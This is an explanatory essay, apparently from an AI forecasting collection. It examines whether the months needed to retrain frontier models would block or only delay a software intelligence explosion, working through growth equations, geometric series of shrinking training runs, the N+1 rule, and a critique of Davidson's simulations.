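# Retraining time in models of a software intelligence explosion

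## The feedback loop and the place of training in it

A software intelligence explosion (SIE) is a hypothesised period in which AI systems improve AI software, the better software makes those systems better researchers, and progress speeds up while the stock of computer hardware stays the same. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described a broader version of the idea. He argued that a machine able to surpass any human at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The software version is limited to how fast AI could improve through better algorithms, data and training methods, without new chips or chip factories.

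Much of the interest in the software loop comes from its speed. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, compares it with two slower loops, one through chip technology and one through chip production. In that comparison, building chip factories takes longest and training new AI models takes the least time. But training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) has still taken months, and a successor cannot do any research until its training ends. This leads to the objection that progress cannot keep accelerating if each new model still needs months of training, even if research becomes ten or a hundred times faster.

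### From training run to research workforce

Developers make a large language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, a neural network starts with random weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across an enormous body of text. This occupies large data centres continuously for months. The resulting base model can continue a text fluently and has learned a lot about the world, but has no particular role.

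Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. It includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, described this phase as far shorter than pretraining but already growing longer and more important for capabilities. The trend has continued. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, although more compute for initial training still helps too. (That report also counts extra computation at the moment of answering as post-training. Here it counts as an inference-time gain, meaning better or cheaper output from a model whose training is over.)

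The developer then deploys the finished model by running copies of it, which serve as the research staff in an SIE. Training takes far more computation than running one copy, so the hardware used for a training run can afterwards run many copies at once. Eth and Davidson estimated that the chips needed to train a frontier model in early 2025 could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second.

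"Software" in this literature covers everything that improves AI apart from more compute. A better network architecture or a cleaner way to filter pretraining data does not help the AI copies already doing research, because their weights came from the old training process. It takes effect when the developer trains a successor. Other improvements can benefit every copy within hours or days, including better prompts, new tools, and quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the same model costs less to run.

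Researchers often measure the slow kind of improvement in effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training software. An algorithm that reaches the same performance with half the computation doubles the effective compute of any run on the same chips. Eth and Davidson estimate that training efficiency doubles roughly every six months, with wide uncertainty. But a gain in training efficiency has no effect until someone trains a model with it.

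### The standard growth model

Most mathematical treatments of an SIE borrow an equation from the economics of innovation. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces it to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones, which accounted for two effects that slow the growth of ideas. The first, "stepping on toes," is that doubling the number of researchers working at once less than doubles their output, because they duplicate work and have to coordinate. The second, "fishing out," is that people find the easy ideas first, so later ones take more effort.

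The version that matters most for the retraining question comes from Davidson and Houlden, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). It has three parts:

$$\dot S = a\,R^{\lambda}\,S^{1-\beta} \qquad\quad R = (bL)^{\alpha}(cC)^{1-\alpha} \qquad\quad L = dS$$

- $S$ is the level of AI software and $\dot S$ is the rate at which it rises.
- $R$ is research effort, which combines cognitive labour $L$ with compute for experiments $C$. The model keeps $C$ constant.
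- $\lambda$ (at most 1) captures duplication among parallel researchers. The lower it is, the more they tread on each other.
- $\beta$ (above 0) captures ideas getting harder to find.
- $\alpha$ (between 0 and 1) is the weight of labour, as against experiments, in research effort.
- $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are constants that fit the model to its starting speed.

Software has no natural unit, so a doubling of $S$ has to be defined. In this model, software doubles when an improvement helps research as much as running twice as many copies would. This puts smarter models and models that are cheaper to run on the same scale, but it takes some guesswork to decide how many extra copies a given gain in intelligence is equivalent to.

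The third equation closes the loop. AI systems do all the research, so labour is proportional to software. Substituting it into the other two and gathering the constants into a single $k$ gives the growth rate of software:

$$\frac{\dot S}{S} = k\,S^{\lambda\alpha-\beta}$$

The sign of the exponent determines whether growth speeds up, which it does if $\lambda\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. The term $\lambda\alpha$ is the benefit of better AI researchers, after losses to duplication and to the fixed supply of experiments, and $\beta$ is the rising difficulty of the work.

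Davidson and Houlden express the exponent using two parameters that are easier to estimate. The first, $p = \lambda\alpha$, measures the diminishing returns to parallel labour. Doubling the number of researchers overnight multiplies the pace of progress by $2^p$, which is an increase of only 23% at their central guess of $p = 0.3$. The second, $r = \lambda\alpha/\beta$, measures the returns to software research, defined as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Progress accelerates when $r$ is above 1.

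A toy example from Eth and Davidson illustrates $r$. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AIs. Suppose the next doubling takes three papers. The two AIs write these in a month and a half, and later doublings come faster still. If the second doubling instead takes six papers and the third takes eighteen, the second lasts three months and the third four and a half, and progress fizzles even though the workforce keeps growing. The boundary between the two cases is $r = 1$, where each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last. The accelerating case has an $r$ of about 1.7, and the fizzling case about 0.6.

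Nobody knows which side of the boundary real AI research would fall on. Eth and Davidson guessed that $r$ lies between about 0.5 and 2 once hardware stops growing. Davidson and Houlden used a median of 1.2 for $r$ and a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

While $r$ settles whether progress accelerates, the question of how sharply needs $p$ as well. The exponent $\lambda\alpha - \beta$ equals $p(1 - 1/r)$, so each doubling of software multiplies the pace of progress by $2^{p(1-1/r)}$. Let $N$ be the number of software doublings it takes for the pace itself to double. Then $N$ steps of that size must make one doubling:

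$$\frac{1}{N} = p\left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right)$$

With $r = 2.5$ and $p = 0.3$, the right-hand side is 0.18, which makes $N$ between 5 and 6. Davidson and Houlden round this to about 5, and the same figure recurs throughout the discussion of retraining. It depends on fairly generous returns. Their own median of $r = 1.2$ gives an $N$ of 20, a much gentler acceleration. The value of $p$ matters just as much, and Davidson and Houlden know of no good evidence for the duplication parameter behind it. Eth and Davidson work through a case with $r = 3$ that ignores duplication, which corresponds to $p = 1$ and an $N$ of 1.5. Software doubles in a month at first, then in 19 days, 12 days, 7.6 days and 4.8 days. If $p$ is 0.3 instead, with $r$ still at 3, each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before rather than 63%.

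If $r$ stays above 1 forever, the equation implies that software reaches infinity by a fixed date, a result called a finite-time singularity. Nobody takes this literally, and Davidson and Houlden prevent it by lowering $r$ a little with each doubling of software until software reaches a ceiling.

The equation can also be disputed for reasons unrelated to training. Its formula for $R$ lets labour make up moderately for scarce experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use nearly the same model but estimate the degree of substitution from data on four AI companies. Their estimates suggest that labour replaces compute easily under one specification and hardly at all under the other. In the second case, an SIE looks implausible however quickly models train.

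### Where the delay went

None of these equations includes a training run. The equation $L = dS$ ties the research workforce at each instant to the level of software at that same instant, so a better pretraining algorithm improves the AI researchers as soon as it is found. Whitfill and Wu's model has the same feature in different notation. Its AI workforce is the quality of the algorithms multiplied by the compute available for running models, divided by the compute needed to run one copy, so any rise in quality enlarges the workforce immediately.

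Instant application is a fair approximation for some improvements. Davidson, in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), considers it appropriate for better prompting, tool use and quantization, and perhaps for fine-tuning. It is a poor approximation for pretraining. Ord makes the wider point that no feedback loop in AI research is instantaneous, and calls the time taken to go once around the loop its generation time.

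Davidson and Houlden do allow for training time when they estimate how fast software progress would be at the start of an SIE. But in their basic model, the pace then rises as though training sped up in step with everything else. They adjust for this in a variant of the model, in which the pace doubles after $N+1$ software doublings instead of $N$.

### A cycle with two steps

Davidson restores the delay by splitting progress into two alternating steps, improving the software and then retraining. In March 2025 he assumed that training took about three months and that frontier releases were one to two years apart, so research filled most of the cycle.

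Suppose a 12-month cycle consists of nine months of research followed by three months of training. If AI makes the research ten times faster but doesn't speed up training, research takes 0.9 months and the whole cycle takes 3.9. If both steps had sped up tenfold, the cycle would take 1.2 months. The tenfold gain in research therefore makes the cycle only a little over three times faster, and most of the remaining time is training. Another tenfold gain in research shortens the cycle only to 3.09 months. Even infinitely fast research could not bring it below three months, which is the objection in its simplest form.

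Research and training need not take turns, as Davidson acknowledges. A lab can keep improving software while its next model trains. Suppose it researches continuously and starts a new training run whenever the last one ends. Models then arrive every three months, only slightly more often than every 3.9 months when the steps alternate. But each model incorporates three months of research at ten times the old speed, which equals 30 months at the old speed. When the steps alternate, each model incorporates only nine months' worth. Overlapping the steps therefore lets the lab keep the whole tenfold gain in research.

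Continuing research during training keeps the work going but does much less to speed up the feedback loop. If training runs take three months, a pretraining improvement found just after one begins takes nearly six months to produce a model that can join the research, unless engineers can add it midway. An improvement found just before a run begins still takes three months. In the meantime, the older model does the research, perhaps at tenfold speed, but pretraining advances don't make it any faster. Training time therefore still limits how often better AI researchers become available, which an SIE depends on. If the stock of chips is fixed, training also takes up chips that could otherwise run experiments or AI researchers.

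Three months was a reasonable estimate of training time for an earlier generation of models, but today's figure is less certain. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data that put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 90 to 100 days on about 25,000 chips. Training runs have since tended to lengthen. In July 2025 the research group Epoch AI fitted a trend to 38 frontier language models and found that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Extrapolating that trend gives roughly seven months for late 2026, though this is not a measurement of any current model. If training takes seven months of the 12-month cycle, tenfold faster research would shorten the cycle only to 7.5 months.

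Longer training runs today need not mean longer runs during an SIE, because developers choose the length. Eth and Davidson point out that developers weigh the cost of computing power against the value of finishing early, which would be much greater if a model could be out of date within weeks. They expect developers to use part of each efficiency gain to shorten runs. If runs shrink quickly enough, infinitely many fit into a finite time.

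## How ever-shorter training runs can fit into a finite time

The idea of fitting endless improvements into a few years is much older than today's training runs. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, applied it to computer hardware. The cost of computing was then halving about every four years. Solomonoff, one of the first AI researchers, reasoned that once artificial computer scientists matched the whole human community in capacity, the cost would halve in two years instead. Cheaper computing would then buy more artificial scientists, who would cut the cost faster still. Two equations describe the loop:

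$$\frac{dc}{dt} = R\,x \qquad\qquad \frac{d\ln x}{dt} = A\,c$$

Here $c$ is the combined capacity of the human and artificial computer science community, with the human community counted as 1. The computing power a dollar buys is $x$, yearly spending is $R$, and the constant $A$ is set so that costs halve every four years, as usual, when $c$ stays at 1. Under these equations, $c$ grows at a rate roughly proportional to its square, so it reaches infinity by a fixed date. If \$100 million buys machines equal to the human community, and spending continues at \$10 million a year, that date is about 11 years away. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, and predicted only that capacity would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

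Later writers reduced the argument to a simple series. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls it a "speed explosion" and quotes a 1996 version by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which computing speed doubles every two years of work as the AI designers experience time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. Ord retells Solomonoff's argument with the same numbers. However many terms one adds, the total never passes four years:

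$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4$$

None of these versions needs a training run. A faster chip speeds up any mind already running on it, and Solomonoff noted that a new machine could quickly copy the contents of an old one's memory. Better training software has no such immediate effect. Eth and Davidson apply the same arithmetic to training runs in their reply to the retraining objection.

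### Splitting an efficiency gain

On a fixed stock of chips, the effective compute of a training run is a product of three things:

$$E = e \times H \times T$$

The efficiency of the training software is $e$, the number of calculations the chips perform per month is $H$, and the length of the run in months is $T$. In an SIE, $H$ stays constant. When $e$ rises, the developer can keep $T$ the same and get a more capable model, keep $E$ the same and get an equally capable model sooner, or get a somewhat more capable model somewhat sooner.

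Eth and Davidson give the example of a two-month run and a 30-fold gain in training efficiency. The developer could use a factor of 3 to shorten the next run to about 20 days and the remaining factor of 10 to make the model more capable. Using the whole gain for capability would leave the run at two months. Using it all for speed would produce a model no better than the last one in two days. (Davidson's note for Forethought adds a condition, that the training work can spread across enough chips at once.)

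A 30-fold gain is nearly five doublings. Eth and Davidson estimate that recent progress has brought one doubling every six months, and at that rate the gain would take about two and a half years. They roughly guess that just after AI takes over the research, a doubling would take a month or two, which would shorten the total to five to ten months.

### Adding up the runs

Suppose each run takes a fraction $k$ of the time of the run before it. If the first lasts $T_1$, the total for all of them is

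$$T_1\,(1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots) = \frac{T_1}{1-k}$$

as long as $k$ is below 1. Eth and Davidson work out two cases with a first run of two months. If each run is 10% shorter than the last ($k = 0.9$), any number of runs fits into 20 months. If each is 25% shorter ($k = 0.75$), any number fits into 8 months. The table adds runs of constant length for comparison, with all times in months.

| | $k = 1$ | $k = 0.9$ | $k = 0.75$ |
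|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Run 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Run 3 | 2 | 1.62 | 1.13 |
| Run 4 | 2 | 1.46 | 0.84 |
| Run 10 | 2 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| First 10 runs together | 20 | 13 | 7.5 |
| All runs together | no limit | 20 | 8 |

In the last column, the tenth run takes four or five days and the twentieth about six hours. The argument matters even if frontier training runs never get as short as six hours (Ord, for one, expects training time to hit a floor), because ten generations of AI in seven and a half months would already be extraordinary.

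The totals are proportional to the length of the first run, which has probably grown since Eth and Davidson wrote. If the first run takes seven months, roughly what the recent trend implies for late 2026, the 8-month total becomes 28 months and the 20-month total becomes 70.

Eth and Davidson's main text requires only that each run be somewhat faster than the last, which, taken literally, isn't quite enough to keep the total time finite. For example, if the $n$th run takes $2/n$ months, the runs last 2 months, 1 month, two-thirds of a month and so on. They shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. The footnote with the mathematics avoids this by requiring each run to shrink by a fixed proportion. This difference determines whether a finite-time singularity can occur, but it matters less for how fast AI could improve in practice, because even at $2/n$ months each, 30 runs fit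 into the first eight months.

### Why research has to accelerate too

The series in $k$ counts only time spent training. Each new run also needs new improvements to training efficiency, which take research time to find. If research and training alternate, the process fits into a finite time only if total research time and total training time are both finite. This is why Eth and Davidson require both $r > 1$ and $k < 1$.

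In the accelerating case of the toy example with AIs writing papers, each research period is a quarter shorter than the last, and together they add up to 8 months. This is the same series as the training runs with $k = 0.75$. But if every doubling had to be followed by a two-month training run that never got shorter, the total time would grow without limit. In the fizzling case, there would be no explosion even if training were instant.

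The two requirements also compete. Any part of an efficiency gain used to shorten a training run does not improve the next AI researchers, so, as Eth and Davidson acknowledge, software progress accelerates less than it would if training took no time. They also concede that keeping $r$ above 1 might rule out making each run shorter than the last, because the developer would need all of every gain for capability to keep research accelerating.

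Eth and Davidson don't put numbers on this, but their toy example can supply some. Suppose the lab retrains after every doubling of training efficiency, and research output rises in proportion to the part of the gain spent on capability. Each doubling requires 1.5 times as many papers as the last. With $k = 0.75$, shortening the run uses up a quarter of the doubled efficiency, so research output rises 1.5-fold rather than 2-fold, just enough to keep up with the extra papers. Every research period then lasts two months, like the first, so the acceleration disappears.

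With $k = 0.9$, research output still rises 1.8-fold per cycle, and each research period takes 83% as long as the one before. All the research then takes 12 months and all the training takes 20. If the two alternate, the total is 32 months, compared with 8 months without retraining. In this example, retraining makes the explosion take four times as long but doesn't prevent it.

More generally, under these assumptions research keeps accelerating and runs keep shrinking only if

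$$2^{\,1/r\,-\,1} < k < 1$$

Some value of $k$ satisfies this whenever $r$ is above 1, so the concession does not rule out an explosion in principle, but it becomes a serious problem when $r$ is only slightly above 1. At $r = 1.2$, the median that Davidson and Houlden used, $k$ has to be greater than 0.89, and training alone takes more than 18 months in total even if the first run takes only two months. Retraining less often would leave more room to shorten each run, but older models would have to do more of the research. And since $r$ must eventually fall as software approaches its limits, an explosion that began with little room to shorten runs could lose that room early.

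This supports Eth and Davidson's conclusion that retraining would probably delay an SIE rather than prevent it, provided that $r$ is comfortably above 1. They cite Davidson's estimate that training would lengthen the time from the first fully automated AI research to superhuman AI by a factor of about one to three. They also think the delay would be useful because it would give society longer to prepare.

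### Run length as an economic choice

A developer could shorten its training runs, but it needs a reason to do so, because every month cut from a run gives up a month of computation that would have made the model better. Eth and Davidson's reason is that when progress is fast, a model trained in a long run is soon outdated.

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, had already turned a version of this reasoning into a formula. They consider a developer that wants the best possible model by a certain deadline. Starting early gives the run more time, while waiting lets it use better chips and algorithms. If hardware and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate $g$, and the run has to keep whatever was available when it started, the best length is

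$$L = \frac{1}{g}$$

A 2022 estimate put the longest worthwhile training run at about 3.6 years when counting only improvements in hardware, and at 1.2 years when counting improvements in algorithms too. A lab that trained for longer would lose to one that started later with better methods.

In an SIE only the software improves, so the formula for the best training length reduces to about 1.44 times the doubling time of training efficiency. Suppose efficiency doubles every month. One lab trains for four months, while another waits two and a half months and then trains for one and a half on the same number of chips, so both finish on the same day. The second lab's algorithm is 5.7 times as efficient, so its model receives about twice the effective compute from well under half the computation. If efficiency doubled every week instead, the best length would be about ten days.

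The formula therefore implies that developers have an incentive to shorten runs at the same rate as software progress speeds up. It may understate this incentive because it counts a model's value only at the deadline, whereas in an SIE a model that finishes training early can also start improving its successor early. But the formula also leaves out the fixed effort of preparing, debugging and testing each run, which would matter more as runs got shorter.

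Frontier training runs have become longer since 2020, even though Epoch AI estimates that algorithms have been improving about threefold a year. Longer runs account for roughly a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. This is consistent with the economic argument. Epoch AI's updated version of the calculation, which includes improving hardware, puts the longest worthwhile run at about nine months, so a lab whose runs take three months can still gain by extending them. Epoch AI expects the trend toward longer runs to reach that limit around 2027.

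The incentive would reverse, favoring shorter runs, once software progress sped up enough. With hardware fixed, a seven-month run becomes too long when training efficiency doubles in less than about five months. Epoch AI estimates that it currently doubles every seven and a half months. If it doubled every month or two after automation, as Eth and Davidson guess, the best run length would fall to roughly six weeks to three months.

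## The price of faster training: one extra doubling of software

In a March 2025 research note for Forethought, Davidson estimated how much software progress is needed to shorten training runs. Each time the pace of progress doubles, training has to take half as long, and halving it uses up one doubling of software. Davidson describes the note as rough and its conclusions as tentative, but the rule is easy to derive and check.

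### From N to N + 1

Without retraining, the pace of progress doubles after $N$ software doublings. Davidson estimates that $N$ is about 5, but it could be as low as 2 or higher than 10.

In the earlier 12-month cycle, research takes nine months and training takes three. For the cycle to run twice as fast with the same balance between the steps, research has to take 4.5 months and training 1.5. Five software doublings, all used for more capable AI researchers, will halve the research time. One more doubling, in training efficiency, lets the developer train an equally capable model with half the computation. If half the computation takes half the time, which depends on how well the work spreads across chips, the whole cycle is twice as fast after six doublings instead of five.

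In general, the extra doubling raises $N$ to $N+1$. Davidson also considers a very aggressive scenario in which the pace doubles with every doubling of software. In that scenario $N$ rises from 1 to 2, so the extra doubling makes up half of all software progress rather than a sixth.

Under this rule, retraining can slow an acceleration but never cancel it, because $N+1$ is finite whenever $N$ is. With $N = 5$, each software doubling shortens the training run to 89% of its previous length, so six doublings halve it.

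### Where "20% longer" comes from

Davidson estimates that acceleration takes only about 20% longer once retraining is included. The quickest way to get that number is to divide 6 by 5. Adding up the times of all the doublings gives nearly the same answer, and the reconstruction below also shows how the delay depends on $N$.

If the pace doubles every $N$ doublings, each doubling takes $2^{-1/N}$ times as long as the one before. Let the first one take $D$. Then all of them together take

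$$D\left(1 + 2^{-1/N} + 2^{-2/N} + \dots\right) = \frac{D}{1 - 2^{-1/N}}$$

The total is $7.7D$ for $N = 5$ and $9.2D$ for $N = 6$, which is 19% more. The table shows the same calculation for other values, with times in units of $D$.

| $N$ without retraining | Total time at $N$ | Total time at $N+1$ | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 71% |
| 2 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 42% |
| 5 | 7.7 | 9.2 | 19% |
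| 10 | 14.9 | 16.4 | 10% |
| 20 | 29.4 | 30.8 | 5% |

The totals cover the time until the singularity, but the percentages also hold for shorter periods. For example, the first doubling of the pace takes exactly half the total time in every case, so at $N = 5$ retraining delays it by the same 19%.

Retraining delays a fast explosion by a far larger percentage than a slow one, but the absolute delay hardly varies, at about 1.4 times $D$ in every row of the table. If the first software doubling takes a month, retraining adds about six weeks, whether the explosion would otherwise have lasted two months or more than two years.

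All of this assumes that training is already short when the explosion begins and that $D$ is the same with and without retraining. Davidson's spreadsheet simulation, which starts with a 100-day training run, instead gives a roughly threefold delay.

### Does training have to keep pace with research?

The rule halves training time whenever research doubles in speed. A developer could instead, for example, put every gain into capability and leave training at three months. In the 12-month example, research would then have to shrink from nine months to three to bring the cycle down to six months, which takes about 7.9 software doublings at $N = 5$, compared with six under the rule.

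Cutting training by more than half would be slightly better. At the start, one doubling used on training saves 1.5 months per cycle, while one used on capability speeds up research by about 15% and saves 1.2 months. The six-month cycle that needs the fewest doublings, 5.8, has five months of research and one of training. From there, the most efficient ratio of research to training stays at five to one (in general, $N$ to one), so both steps shrink together and each further halving of the cycle takes exactly six doublings. If the steps alternate, keeping them in proportion is therefore close to the best a developer can do.

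If research continues during training instead, we need a different argument for proportion. Suppose a lab trains models back to back, each for $T$ months. A model's training methods are $T$ months old when it starts work and $2T$ months old when its successor replaces it, so on average they are $1.5T$ months out of date.

If training efficiency doubles every month and runs take three months, the model doing the research is on average 4.5 doublings behind the lab's best methods. Halving the length of the runs would save 2.25 of those doublings but give up one doubling of effective compute, which is clearly worth it. If runs took only one month, halving them would save three-quarters of a doubling and still give up one, so the lab should not shorten them. The best run length is a little under one doubling time of training efficiency. It therefore halves when the doubling time halves, as the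 rule assumes.

The proportion therefore makes sense as a target under either arrangement, but it is unclear whether developers would follow it. Epoch AI found that frontier training runs have recently grown longer, which gives the rule no empirical support. If those runs were still shorter than was economically optimal, though, the trend is also weak evidence of what developers would do under much faster progress.

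The rule also requires training time to keep halving for as long as progress accelerates. Ord shows that growth can approach a vertical asymptote only if the time for each cycle of the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero.

### Why one doubling may be too low a price

Even if training can always get faster, the rule wrongly treats the sixth doubling as having no effect on research. In the growth model that $N$ comes from, every software doubling makes the next one harder to find. Normally the improved AI researchers compensate for that, but a doubling used to shorten training doesn't make the researchers any better.

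The size of this effect follows from the equations in the first section. Let $\tau$ be the length of a training run relative to its length at the start. On fixed hardware, a run half as long has half the effective compute, so research labour is proportional to $S\tau$ instead of $S$. The growth rate $g$ of software is then

$$g \propto (S\tau)^{p}\,S^{-\beta}$$

If training time stays in proportion to research time, $\tau$ is proportional to $1/g$. Substituting this and solving for $g$ gives

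$$g \propto S^{\frac{p-\beta}{1+p}} = S^{\frac{1}{N(1+p)}}$$

because $p - \beta$ equals $1/N$. The pace therefore doubles every $N(1+p)$ software doublings. With $p = 0.3$ and $N = 5$, that is 6.5 doublings rather than 6. With $N = 20$, which corresponds to Davidson and Houlden's median value of $r$, it is 26 rather than 21. The delay is then close to 30% at every value of $N$, and the reassuring 5% in the last row of the table disappears.

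A second difficulty is that the model measures software in equivalents of extra AI copies, but halving the length of a training run uses up a doubling of *training efficiency*, which is a different unit. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that using such a doubling to train a better model is worth about 1.7 software doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden settle on 2. With that value, $N(1+p)$ becomes $N(1+2p)$, so 5 becomes 8 and acceleration takes nearly 60% longer.

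These corrections depend on $p$ and the exchange rate, which are both uncertain, so the 60% figure is no more reliable than the 20% figure. Improvements that need no new training run, such as better prompts or more efficient inference, would shorten the delay. Davidson's qualitative claim still holds, because the exponent is positive whenever $p$ is larger than $\beta$, so progress that would accelerate without retraining still accelerates with it. The claim that the delay is small at central parameter values looks weaker.

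### The rule in a simulation

Davidson and Houlden built the $N+1$ rule into a variant of their August 2025 model. The basic version steps forward one software doubling at a time, and each doubling takes $2^{e}$ times as long as the last. The exponent $e$ is $p(1/r - 1)$, which equals $-1/N$. The retraining variant replaces $e$ with

$$\frac{e}{1+|e|}$$

With $N = 5$, this changes the exponent from $-1/5$ to $-1/6$, as the rule requires.

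The derivation in the paper contains a sign slip. It sets $e$ equal to $1/N$ and first replaces it with $e/(1+e)$. Since $e$ is actually negative in the accelerating case, that expression would turn $-1/5$ into $-1/4$, and retraining would speed up the explosion. The absolute value in the final formula fixes this. (The final formula as printed also has $\lambda$ where it should have $p$.)

Davidson and Houlden then reran their Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the model many times with parameters drawn at random. Full automation of AI research initially makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. The parameter $r$ varies over the range given earlier, $p$ ranges from 0.15 to 0.6, and software reaches its ceiling after the equivalent of 6 to 16 years of recent AI progress. A "year of progress" means one year of AI progress at the recent overall rate. Davidson and Houlden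 attribute half of that progress to growing compute, so with hardware fixed, software has to improve six times as fast as it did recently to produce three years of progress in one year.

| Outcome | Without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more years of progress within 1 year | 56% | 57% |
| 3 or more years of progress within 4 months | 41% | 41% |
| 10 or more years of progress within 1 year | 17% | 19% |
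| 10 or more years of progress within 4 months | 12% | 14% |

Adding retraining to the model barely changes the results, and where it does, it raises the odds of extreme outcomes. Some of that increase is probably chance, because the same model seems to vary by about a percentage point between sets of runs. Without retraining, it gives 57% and 18% for the two one-year outcomes in the paper's main results, but 56% and 17% in this comparison. Davidson and Houlden advise against taking more than one significant figure seriously.

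The odds don't fall, partly because the simulation contains no extremely sharp accelerations for the rule to blunt. The fastest combination of parameters it can draw, $r = 3.6$ and $p = 0.6$, has an $N$ of 2.3. It can't produce the aggressive scenario with $N = 1$, which is impossible for any value of $r$ when $p$ is at most 1.

The odds may rise because the rule also applies in reverse. As progress slows, a developer can use longer training runs, and doubling a run's length doubles its effective compute. In the variant, progress therefore slows more gradually. Every simulated explosion slows eventually, because $r$ falls with each doubling until software reaches its limit.

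For a typical draw, the retraining variant barely weakens the acceleration but greatly reduces the later slowdown. With the median values $r = 1.2$ and $p = 0.3$, and software able to double 40 times before it reaches the ceiling, progress accelerates for only the first seven doublings. By then a doubling takes 87% as long as the first did, in both the basic model and the retraining variant. After 30 doublings, the next takes 23 times as long as the first in the basic model but only 10 times as long in the variant.

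### Is the slowdown really gentler?

The reverse rule holds up to a point. A lab that cuts its training runs from eight weeks to two gives up two doublings of effective compute, and it regains them if it lets the runs grow back to eight weeks. The economics of run length also favour lengthening the runs.

Near the ceiling, the rule makes software progress too fast. With $r$ down to 0.1 and $p$ at 0.3, the exponent $e$ is 2.7, so in the basic model the next doubling takes 6.5 times as long as the one before. In the variant it takes only 1.7 times as long. Because $e/(1+|e|)$ can never exceed 1, no doubling takes more than twice as long as its predecessor, however few discoveries are left to make. That limit would be reasonable for a lab that had run out of new ideas and was only training for longer and longer, but the variant counts the gains as better software, which longer runs don't discover.

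Longer runs also have to fit into the period the results cover. A three-week run can double in length four times before it takes up most of a year, but only twice within four months. The model has no such limit because it does not include the length of a run and adjusts only the time each software doubling takes. The rise from 17% to 19% is therefore weak evidence that retraining makes a dramatic explosion more likely.

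The near-equality of the other figures is also weaker evidence than it looks. The simulation starts at full automation, and the variant assumes that from then on training speeds up at exactly the same rate as research. It can therefore show the effect of that adjustment under the $N+1$ rule, but not what happens to a lab whose training runs still take months when its research suddenly becomes ten times faster.

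## A simulation that starts with a 100-day training run

Davidson's March 2025 note for Forethought also includes a spreadsheet model of the harder case, in which a lab automates its research while its training runs are still long. The model begins just after the lab has trained the first system that can do all of the lab's AI research. Training that system took 100 days and $10^{29}$ floating-point operations (FLOP) of compute. The spreadsheet calculates the time from that point to the finite-time singularity.

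### Training that never stops

When the initial run ends, all of its chips become free. The simulation then uses half of them to find better algorithms and the other half to keep training the same system, so the lab never starts again from random weights. Each further day of training adds to the system's accumulated total, and adds more as the algorithms improve. The productivity of the AI workforce rises in proportion to that total.

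The comparison version has no training at all. Every new algorithm improves the whole workforce as soon as someone finds it.

Davidson describes all this in words, but three equations come close to reproducing the published output:

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = \frac{e}{200} \qquad\quad \frac{dQ}{dt} = \frac{E}{60} \qquad\quad e = Q^{\,r}$$

Here $E$ is the effective compute accumulated in the system, $Q$ is cumulative research and $e$ is the efficiency of the training software. All three start at 1, and time is in days. The first equation follows from the fact that half the chips would take 200 days to repeat the original run with the original algorithms. In the second, research at its starting speed would double $Q$ in 60 days. In the comparison version, research runs at speed $e$ instead of $E$.

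Davidson ran the model for four values of $N$, the number of software doublings needed to double the pace of progress, and repeated three of them with a 30-day initial run. All times in the table are in months.

| $N$ | Implied $r$ | First software doubling | Singularity without retraining | With retraining, 100-day first run | With retraining, 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
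| 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.1 | 3 | 10 | not given |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the explosion last 3 to 3.5 times as long if the initial training run takes 100 days, and 2 to 2.5 times as long if it takes 30 days.

The $r$ column is not in Davidson's tables but is calculated from $N$ by assuming $p = 1$. The results are round numbers, which suggests that Davidson chose these values of $r$ and made the same assumption. If so, doubling the AI workforce doubles the pace of research, a far stronger feedback than under Davidson and Houlden's later central guess of $p = 0.3$.

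The initial pace of software progress also differs between rows. Davidson wanted software to double about once a month at first, roughly ten times the recent pace, but in the last row it doubles in half a month. Part of that explosion's speed therefore comes from its faster start rather than its low $N$.

The simulation also appears to have the comparison lab using only half its chips for research, although Davidson describes it as using all of them. Using all of them should make its research twice as fast at the start, but software initially takes 35 days to double in both versions of the $N = 3$ case. If the comparison lab used all its chips, it would reach the singularity in about 2.5 months instead of 5, and the delay from retraining would be about sixfold. The published threefold delay seems to leave out the research lost while training uses some of the chips.

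### Why the first months bring so little

When the simulation starts, the system has already been trained for 100 days on all the chips. Training it for ten more days on half the chips adds only 5% to that, however good the research has been in the meantime, because new algorithms don't improve the training it has already had.

Davidson gives running totals for the $N = 3$ case: $1.6 \times 10^{29}$ effective FLOP after 60 days, $2.5 \times 10^{29}$ after 100 and $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ after 200. Subtracting each total from the next gives the effective FLOP added by the new training. The amounts below are multiples of the original run.

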